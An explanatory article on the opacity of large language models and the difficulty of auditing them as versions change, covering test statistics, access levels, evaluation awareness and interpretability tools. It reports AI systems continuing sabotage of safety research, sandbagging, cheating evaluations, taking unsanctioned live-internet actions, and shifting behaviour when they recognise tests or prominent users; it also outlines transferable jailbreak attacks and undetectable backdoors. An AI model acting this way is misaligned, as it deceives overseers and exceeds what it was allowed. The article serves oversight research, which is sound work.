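# Opacity of large AI models and the difficulty of keeping oversight as models change

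## What makes a large model opaque, and what an audit must establish

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is opaque when someone who must judge it cannot tell why it behaves as it does. People use the term most often for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The companies that build these models have every number in them and can record every step of a calculation, yet they often cannot explain what the models do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?* quotes him to show that the people who build AI are themselves troubled.

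Large AI models are opaque, so nobody can tell whether one is safe for a particular use just by inspecting it. People have to rely on tests and partial measurements instead. Oversight is even harder because developers keep releasing new models and adjusting the ones already in use, so a finding may describe a version that has since been replaced.

### How developers make, change and serve a model

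A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the user's text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

The adjustable parts are easiest to see in a perceptron, a very simple network from 1958 that Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses to introduce neural networks. Its output unit multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products, and gives one if the sum passes a threshold and zero if it does not:

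output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, otherwise 0

For example, a unit might have inputs 1, 0 and 1, multipliers 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2, and a threshold of 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the output is zero. Raising the first multiplier to 0.8 brings the sum to 0.6, and the output becomes one. These multipliers are called weights. In a modern network, the units output graded values, each layer of units feeds the next, and there are billions or hundreds of billions of weights. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and they are recomputed for each question while the weights stay the same.

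A model's weights start out random. A training program corrects them by running the model on passages from an enormous collection of text and comparing its prediction of each next token with the token that follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.7 for 50%. For each weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly. Engineers wrote the rule for correcting the weights but not the procedure that the trained weights carry out, and no document describes that procedure.

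Continuing a text is not the same as answering a question, so developers train the model further in a stage called post-training. They use example conversations, ratings that people or other models give to its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. This stage produces much of what a user notices, such as the tone, the refusals and a good part of the skill at mathematics. Most updates are also made through post-training, since repeating the first run costs far more. Like the first run, post-training makes a long series of small corrections to the weights. Because a weight may take part in many behaviours, a correction meant for one can shift others.

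A version is a model with a particular set of weights, and users rarely use a version on its own. The developer adds written instructions that the model receives before the user's message, filters (often smaller models) that block some questions and answers, and settings such as the amount of randomness in picking each token. The version and these additions together make up the served model, which users access by name. The developer can rewrite the instructions without changing the weights, or substitute another version, while keeping the same name. Either change can make an earlier finding false.

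### What an audit is, and who carries one out

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed beforehand. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a similar definition from a recent MIT Press book, which describes an audit as a rigorous evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to an AI system. An audit therefore tests a specific claim that could turn out to be false, unlike research that explores a model to see what it does.

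Who examines the model also matters. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's examination of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance", and he says the value of any internal audit depends on how much power and independence the unit doing it has. A workable definition of an audit for large models is therefore an examination of a model, against a stated claim or standard, by someone other than the team that built it.

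A developer's own safety staff can qualify as auditors if they work separately from the people who build the model. They see the most, but they work for the company whose model they are auditing. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release. Independent organisations do similar work, including METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Outsiders depend on the access the developer gives them, which ranges from only sending the model questions to examining its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, reports that developers typically grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing,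 scope and publication of the results.

Cen and Alur use "third party" only for an auditor that the audited organisation did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist, and call a hired outsider "external". Brundage and colleagues use the term more loosely, and treat payment by the audited company as a form of dependence that should be reduced.

The same paper proposes that auditors of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems, cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Opacity hinders some of these checks more than others. An auditor can check whether a company guards its weights against theft without knowing how the weights work. But predicting whether the model will pursue a wrong goal in a situation nobody has tried depends on understanding why it behaves as it does, and opacity is the main obstacle to that.

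Some laws already specify when audits must happen. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. The EU's AI Act instead ties its conformity assessments for high-risk systems to market entry and any later substantial modification. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues think that a finding that is correct when it is made may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

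Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption, such as that the model complies with a rule, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The presumption determines who carries the burden of proof. If the model is presumed compliant, the auditor has to demonstrate a fault; otherwise, someone has to demonstrate that there is none. The threshold for overturning the presumption then determines how often auditors will fail a sound model or pass a bad one. These choices matter more when the model is opaque. If nobody can inspect the reasons for its behaviour, the evidence will often be inconclusive, and the result will then depend on the initial presumption.

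An auditor may find that a model never disclosed another user's data in 5,000 test conversations, but the claim that it does not disclose such data covers every conversation anyone will ever have with it. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under others because they know what holds it up. An auditor who cannot tell why a model behaves as it does has no such knowledge to add to the test results.

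A claim about "the model" means little until the auditor says which version she examined and with which instructions, filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance, and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

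### Definitions of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep its methods secret, or the person examining them may lack the technical skill to follow them. The third source, which is the one that interests philosophers, is a possible mismatch between how a machine optimises over a huge number of dimensions and how people reason and find meaning. Disclosure can address secrecy, and training or expert help can address a lack of skill, but the mismatch has no such obvious remedy. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* makes the fair criticism that Burrell never defines opacity itself.

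*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to an agent and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. A process can therefore be opaque to one person but not another, and this can change over time. Which elements are relevant also varies. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see and another skips as trivial. In an audit, the claim being examined determines which elements are relevant.

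Humphreys argues that a person may be unable to know the elements because some computations are so fast and complex that no human or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models, on the grounds that neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to an output. Creel had already argued that speed is irrelevant to opacity, and her argument holds for language models as well. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but this isn't a problem because a person can go through the steps afterwards.

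Size is a better explanation of opacity, but an incomplete one. A model with a hundred billion weights performs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions per token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about a hundred trillion. Checking them at one a second would take some three million years. Yet a million people could read out all the weights in little more than a day, at one a second each, without understanding the model any better. Creel finds a further source of opacity in how steps combine. Someone may trace each step and still not see how together they produce the result, or how much any one of them contributed. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

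Creel divides transparency into three forms and holds that a system can have any one of them without the others. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Climate models can lack it even though people wrote every line, because programmers keep adding local patches that work for no principled reason and make it harder to tell what the whole model computes. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it, so they overlooked integration errors in standard software until a team ran the same model on two packages and compared the results. *Run* transparency is knowledge of one actual run, on particular hardware and data. It matters for balloon-borne telescopes because cosmic rays flip bits in their electronics, which nobody could discover by reading the program.

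Under this scheme, language models are more transparent in some ways than in others. They have a fair amount of structural transparency, because the code that runs one is short and orderly compared with that of a climate model, and a competent engineer can say what each part computes. Run transparency depends on access. The developer can log the hidden instructions, filters and hardware behind a given answer, but an outside auditor usually cannot. Functional transparency has to be judged for two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that the learning produces. Creel concludes that people know how deep networks learn but not how the learned procedure arrives at its results. Auditors might also heed her warning that following one input through to its output does not make a system transparent, since that input may have taken an easy path, such as one that immediately triggers an error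 message.

Philosophers still disagree about what opacity is. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that the word can refer either to a property of the system or to the situation of the people who face it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees with the tradition that follows Humphreys, arguing that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person judging. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to their developers' neglect of good software engineering.

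Better instruments might help if the trouble lies with the people judging the system, but if it lies with the system itself, developers would have to build something else. Bad engineering is a better explanation for the opacity of patched-up climate code than for that of language models, which are hard to understand because of weights that no engineer wrote. A related criticism does apply to machine learning, though. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Bryon Aragam's view that even the biggest and deepest network can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". If he is right, today's models are opaque partly because of how companies chose to build them, and large networks need not be opaque.

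San Pedro (2020) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This view suits auditing because an auditor may learn enough about a model to settle one claim while most of the rest stays obscure.

### Secrecy, complexity and unpredictability

Disclosure can make a model less opaque to outsiders when the company is keeping information secret, but not when the company itself does not understand the model. Writers on AI policy often use the same word for both conditions. When Brundage and colleagues call the building and safeguarding of frontier systems "largely opaque" to outsiders, they mean in good part that companies keep the details confidential. *Seeing without knowing* criticizes the ideal of transparency for confusing the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

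A complex system has many interacting parts, but the people responsible for it can still understand it. When a part fails in an airliner, investigators can usually identify it and say what it was for, because engineers gave every part a function and documented it. Creel attributes the opacity of a large climate or cosmology simulation to its size, since a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand. In a neural network, engineers do not assign functions to the individual units, and a diagram of how the units connect does not show what each one does.

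People can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to explain it, or understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. Creel cites a 1978 model by Ray Fair in which a strong economy is enough to get the governing party re-elected. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists have refused to count it as a satisfying theory until somebody explains what produces it. With a lottery machine, everyone understands how it works, but no one can predict which ball will drop. Language models are partly like this, because the program usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A developer can turn off the random draw and get nearly the same answer every time, but this doesn't make the reasons for the answer any clearer.

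### Three cases

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, code, training data, and a full record of the training. This is more than many "open-weight" models come with, since they are released without the data. Neither secrecy nor lack of skill would then keep an expert reader from understanding the model, but the mismatch that Burrell described would remain just as large. The reader would have structural transparency, and could get run transparency by running the model on her own machine, but would still lack functional transparency of the learned procedure. By Humphreys's definition, the model would still be opaque to everyone at present.

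Whether a published model is *essentially* opaque is harder to say. No person could know every one of its weights and activations. But if researchers found a shorter description that was enough to answer the auditor's question, the individual numbers might no longer be relevant elements, much as nobody needs the position of each molecule to know how warm water is. Publication does give the auditor a fixed copy on which she can run any experiment she likes.

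A lender might score loan applicants with a secret formula. Every applicant starts with 300 points, gains 4 for each year in the current job and 2 for each thousand of income, and loses 50 for each missed payment. Anyone above 450 gets the loan. A rejected applicant cannot tell why she failed, but any employee who has the formula can explain it to her in a minute. Under Humphreys's definition, the process is opaque to the applicant and transparent to the employee at the same moment.

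Publishing the scoring formula in a single sentence would end the opacity, but an auditor might not need it published. If she can submit invented applicants and see their scores, and knows that the formula only adds up fixed multiples of three quantities, she can recover it completely from four applications: one with all three quantities at zero, and three that each set a different quantity to one and leave the others at zero. This method doesn't work for a language model, because nobody knows beforehand what form the learned procedure takes.

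But the formula does not explain everything. The applicant's file may record a missed payment that never happened, and finding that error requires looking at the run and its data. Creel gives the example of scores that predict re-offending for bond and sentencing decisions in the United States. These scores often rely on the number of prior arrests, so they reflect any racial bias in whom the police stop, and reading the algorithm would not reveal that bias.

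The last case is a radiologist who feels sure that something is wrong with a scan but cannot say what she saw. She is right about such scans far more often than chance would allow. She is skilled and is hiding nothing, but her judgement is opaque both to the hospital and to herself. People trust such experts, so why should they ask more of a machine?

Humphreys has some sympathy with that view. Creel reports that in his earlier work he was willing to give up on transparency where it was unattainable, and to improve models by trial and error as black boxes. She grants that a record of success counts, but replies that inputs and outputs alone are not an explanation on some leading accounts of explanation, and that malfunctions are harder to detect in a system nobody can inspect. She also notes that doctors tend to distrust diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even where it reduces errors.

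Another difference seems at least as important for audits. The hospital trusts the radiologist on her record because she will be much the same radiologist next month. A language model's record belongs to one version, served in one way, and the company may replace that version next month and keep the name. The record can justify trust in an opaque model as long as the model stays the same, but auditors would have to find out how far it justifies trust in the replacement. A model also answers many people at once, so a fault in it appears everywhere the model is used.

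### The argument that versions outrun verification

These difficulties combine into an argument that versions of large models change faster than anyone can verify them. It has four premises:

1. Tests of outputs alone cannot show that a rare or concealed fault is absent.
2. Methods for looking inside a model recover only part of what is there, and the work grows with scale.
3. Evidence about one version does not automatically hold for the next.
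4. Versions arrive faster than auditors can gather fresh evidence.

Therefore the models in use are at best partly verified.

In this argument, verifying a model means having enough evidence for a stated claim, at a stated level of confidence, about the model people are actually using. The premises about tests and about looking inside the model concern a single version, and would apply equally if all development stopped. The other two premises concern change over time, and the argument needs both. If findings carried over reliably from each version to the next, the pace of releases would hardly matter, and if releases were rare, auditors could start afresh with each one.

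The argument would fail if a method could completely verify a version in an afternoon, or if there were a dependable way to show that an update had left the relevant behaviour unchanged. It also doesn't apply to some narrow claims, such as that a certain filter was running on a certain day. Brundage and colleagues accept that audit findings quickly become outdated, and they conclude that auditing has to become continuous, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews. The argument's conclusion is also imprecise, because "partly verified" could describe a model with one untested behaviour or a model that outsiders questioned for a week without ever examining its internals.

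## What testing from outside can and cannot show

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as the public knew, the developers of the leading commercial models had given outside auditors little more than this. The argument that new versions appear faster than they can be verified starts from the premise that such tests cannot show that a rare or concealed fault is absent. Part of the case for that premise is arithmetic, and the rest depends on whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

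### Grades of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish audits by what the developer lets the auditor see and do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input she chooses | Standard test sets, attacks that people write by hand, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Attacks that those probabilities guide |
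| White-box | Weights and activations, and permission to retrain the model | Attacks that a program computes from the weights, study of the internals, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results, help from its staff | Checks on data and methods, and tests aimed at what the developer left out |

An attack, in this field, is an input designed to make a model fail. With black-box access, an auditor has to guess at an attack, try it and adjust. Training calculates which change to each weight would reduce the model's error, and an auditor who has the weights can use much the same calculation to find which change to the input would make a forbidden answer more likely. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but approximations work well enough to produce effective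 attacks. Many of these look like gibberish, and a person typing questions would almost never find them.

Outsiders have some of this power. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the calculation on an openly released model and sending the result to the closed one. But outsiders cannot retrain the closed model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability its developer tried to remove comes back. They also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so when it refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the refusal comes from the weights or from a filter the developer could remove at short notice.

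Documents and staff help the auditor decide where to look. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. According to Cen and Alur, the company did not detect the problem until 2019. They suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting. They also point out that the same data and procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Documents alone therefore cannot establish how a particular version behaves.

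That is one reason Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit, and see more merit in it than Casper and colleagues do. Such access gives evidence about the system people will use and exposes few trade secrets. Auditors can also easily rerun the same test after the developer changes the model, which matters a good deal if new versions come out quickly.

They do not claim that black-box testing is always enough, and the disagreement largely depends on which claim is being audited. Black-box tests suit claims about what usually happens much better than claims about what never happens. New York's hiring law, for example, concerns how often a tool selects people from different groups, and an auditor can estimate such rates by sampling. Cen and Alur also formalise a requirement that the *worst* output over a whole range of inputs stay below some level of harm, which no finite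 sample can guarantee without further assumptions about the model.

Developers worry that deeper access would leak their weights or methods. Casper and colleagues say a company can run an auditor's programs on its own servers without releasing the weights, or have the auditor work in a secure room on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. It can also require the auditor to sign a contract like those financial auditors sign. The researchers think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level posed by the company's own employees, but concede that nobody has yet designed remote access that is both flexible and secure enough.

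### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs independently from the uses she cares about, and the model passes every time. If the model fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

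If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that is 30,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 300 million clean tests.

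The auditor's conclusion depends on the presumption she starts with. Suppose a rule allows one failure in a million uses. If she presumes that the model complies, 10,000 tests without a failure give her no reason to reject that presumption, and the model passes. If she presumes that it does not comply, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure to overturn the presumption. The results differ because a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. Cen and Alur warn about this asymmetry in New York's law, which calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the presumption.

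The formula can also make test results look stronger than they are. It assumes that the tests are independent, but 10,000 rewordings of 100 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, for which the limit is 3%. It also covers only one claim. If an auditor checks 20 independent claims, and each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. Cen and Alur list this problem of repeated testing among the limitations of their framework.

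The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure she sees. If her method catches only a share s of failures, the limit rises to 3/(sn), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the limit. The value of s may be unknown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for models that would sabotage safety research. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a few. People reviewed a sample of those and judged them all false alarms. The researchers found the grader hard to tune without confirmed sabotage to calibrate against, so we don't know what share of real sabotage it would have caught.

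Testers seldom sample conversations at random. A skilled team searches for failures, and if it finds none after weeks of trying, that is better evidence of reliability than the same number of ordinary conversations without a failure. But nobody knows how to use the result of such a search to estimate how often the model will fail in public use.

### Whether test inputs resemble real ones

Applying a test result to real use assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones and that the model behaves similarly in both settings. Anthropic names similar conditions when it considers how much a worrying transcript from one of its own audits should change its view of the risk in deployment.

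Some users try to make the model fail, and they send inputs that testers did not think of. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed in a 2022 theoretical result that someone who trains a model can even deliberately plant certain faults that no feasible amount of testing will find.

UK AISI's follow-up in April 2026 shows how much test results depend on the choice of inputs. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran two kinds of test on four Claude models. The first gave the model research work with opportunities for sabotage. The second placed it partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. They found no sabotage in the first kind of test. In the second, Claude Mythos Preview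 actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. An auditor who had run only the first kind would therefore have found no sabotage by any of the four models. Because the second kind of test uses an artificial situation, these percentages do not estimate how often sabotage happens in real work.

### Evaluation awareness

Cen and Alur compare auditing a hiring algorithm with auditing the people who do the hiring. Staff who know they are being watched can misreport their preferences, whereas Cen and Alur call the results of black-box AI audits "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is reasonable for a program that scores job applications, but a large language model is closer to the staff because it may recognise the audit. Cen and Alur themselves list making sure that audit evidence reflects how a system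 behaves once deployed as an open problem.

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is best kept separate from any resulting change in behaviour, since a model can notice a test and behave as usual. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two such changes that worry policymakers. The model may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, known as sandbagging, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

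The AISI case study measured awareness by counting how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted and, separately, by asking them to tell tests from real use. Across the test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test unprompted in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release snapshot of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, so awareness, by this measure, does not always rise from one model to the next.

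Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but when the researchers asked directly, it was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from ordinary work, by two or three percentage points in some settings. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read GPT-5's full reasoning and may have missed any mentions there.

The same experiment shows how well testers can disguise a test. One model plays the user and makes up the results of every command the tested model runs. Souly and colleagues copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and used real tasks from their coworkers' logs. Models were mostly no better than chance at telling these simulations from the originals, and the best scored 62%. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests in this setting because the situations were unusually sensitive,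 as the models often remarked.

More realistic test settings cannot entirely prevent a model from suspecting a test, because a request to weaken a model's self-preservation would look odd anywhere. Souly and colleagues observe that if models received such requests in real work too, the same suspicion would arise there, and the tests would still be representative. However, models do not yet perform most of the riskiest tasks.

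Recognising a test seems to change how some models behave, but not others. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such passages, which is evidence that recognising the test caused the change. But Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which similar edits had little effect on several openly released models. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a given model will behave differently when it recognises a test, or that it won't.

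Researchers also disagree about why models alter their behaviour in tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* proposes that models do so to please AI researchers, rather than as a strategy to deceive them. The paper reports that models still suspect a test after researchers tell them they are deployed, and it presents this as evidence against strategic deception. If this explanation is right, some of the misconduct seen in tests may be a performance for researchers, and tests could overstate the danger as easily as understate it.

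Other errors can also make a model look worse or more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that seem to solve a hard task but have actually exploited a weakness in the test. In July 2026, agents in AISI's own hacking tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 created an account on a code-sharing site and tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project. AISI, as quoted by Willison, is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. A model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid.

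Six days after releasing its flagship model in September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical commentary, notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in half the instances of one contrived test, and suggests that the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them. This suspicion is hard to refute, because a model's silence then counts as evidence of awareness as much as a remark does. AISI asked models to sort tests from real transcripts, which can at least produce evidence for or against awareness. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests, and that this effect becomes harder to detect as models improve.

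### Models that respond to who is asking

A model can also respond to the auditor's identity. Claude Code, for example, includes the user's account email address in the text the model receives. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested what happens when only the user's identity changes.

The study created four groups of 70 user identities: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. For each of four tasks, the model received the same 100 or so items from every user. It had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or handle a possibly harmful request. The user's identity should not have affected the model's response in any of the tasks.

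The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some names had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, while with Emily Bender suspicion rose by 14 points.

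The researchers then tested Askell's name on 24 models from six families. It lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 after correction for the number of tests. The newer models had mostly stopped mentioning who the user was. GLM-4.6 discussed this in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

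This evidence is limited. A model's predictions about its conduct may not match what it does, and the researchers saw no effect in pilot tasks with clear right answers. They also chose a list of names that leaned towards safety researchers. But the direction of the effect was consistent, and an auditor could not correct for it with a fixed list of names, because the most influential names differ between models. On another model, GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name produced the largest shift and Askell's ranked 45th.

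A prominent safety researcher who tests a model from her work account may be measuring how it treats prominent safety researchers rather than ordinary users. Cen and Alur mention "sock puppet" audits, in which a program impersonates ordinary users, and these would avoid that error. But an auditor who used only invented names would miss any special treatment of real and powerful people, so she would need to test with both invented and real names.

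### The comparison with medicine

If outcomes are what matter, perhaps auditors should worry less about what happens inside the model. The philosopher Alex John London makes the best case for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of why it helps. They rely on such drugs because trials have shown their effects.

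London points out that medicine has a long record of treatments that made sense in theory but turned out to be useless or harmful when tested. An explanation can therefore create false confidence, and a hospital that insists on one may end up with a less accurate tool and sicker patients. He would have regulators demand careful testing for a particular use instead. Explanations of AI models call for the same caution. Casper and colleagues, who favour looking inside models, report that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

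Drug trials and model tests have the same statistical limit. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. Regulators accept this uncertainty, partly because they keep monitoring drugs after approval. Would the same approach work for a language model?

Testing from outside is enough to support some claims about a model. Suppose a hospital uses one fixed version of a model to read chest scans, and auditors mix in test cases that resemble real scans and carry no sign of being tests. Errors also come to light fairly soon. An auditor could trust the measured error rate without knowing anything about the weights, much as a doctor can trust aspirin without knowing how it works.

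The comparison with drug trials weakens when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Medical researchers keep expectations from affecting results by blinding the trial, so that neither patient nor doctor knows who has received the drug. Realistic simulations are meant to blind the model. In AISI's experiment, this mostly worked for everyday programming but failed for the sabotage scenarios, where concealment would matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in situations such as resisting shutdown. The comparison also weakens because some users work hard to make a model fail, and drugs have no such adversaries.

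The other difficulty, as in the comparison with the radiologist, is that models get replaced. Experience with aspirin accumulates year after year, but a company may replace a model after three months. Heavy use can partly make up for the short time. If auditors could check just 1% of 100 million daily uses, they would have a million cases with real inputs in a real setting by the end of the first day. If they found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to three in a million. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for shifting the emphasis of oversight towards gradual release and live monitoring.

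Monitoring a model in use detects a failure only after it has happened, and only if whoever checks the record can recognize it. A made-up legal citation is easy to check the same day, but a flaw that a model introduces into a company's code may surface only after the version that wrote it is no longer available.

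## Looking inside a model, and what scale does to the task

White-box access lets an auditor look for the cause of a fault without first triggering it. The argument's second premise is that methods for looking inside a model recover only part of what is there and require more work as models get larger.

The auditor learns little from looking at units one by one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random units of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling, and found that a unit typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of high and low activations across many units, and fits in more concepts than it has units by using directions that barely overlap. If this is right, the auditor has to find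 the directions. The paper's Golden Gate Bridge example shows how she might find one.

### Probes

Suppose the auditor wants to know when a model's activations carry information about the bridge. She collects a thousand passages that discuss it and a thousand that don't, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. A typical probe makes the same calculation as the perceptron, with the activations as its inputs. Finally, she tests the probe on passages she kept out of its training.

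Probes take little compute to run, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are starting to appear in production systems. But the auditor has to choose the concept beforehand and find examples of it. This is easy for the bridge but much harder for a concealed fault, because she can't collect a thousand examples of a model pursuing a goal that nobody suspects.

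A probe may also recover information that the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The activations might show that a passage is about the bridge while the model's answer depends on something else. To find out, the auditor would have to change that part of the activations and see whether the answer changes.

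### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without anyone having to list them first. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Its encoder turns the activations at one layer into a far longer list of numbers, one for each feature, and replaces any negative number with zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number:

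x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest of the loss is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the features and is weighted by λ. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each token mostly with a few features. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features per token, and nobody could make sense of the result.

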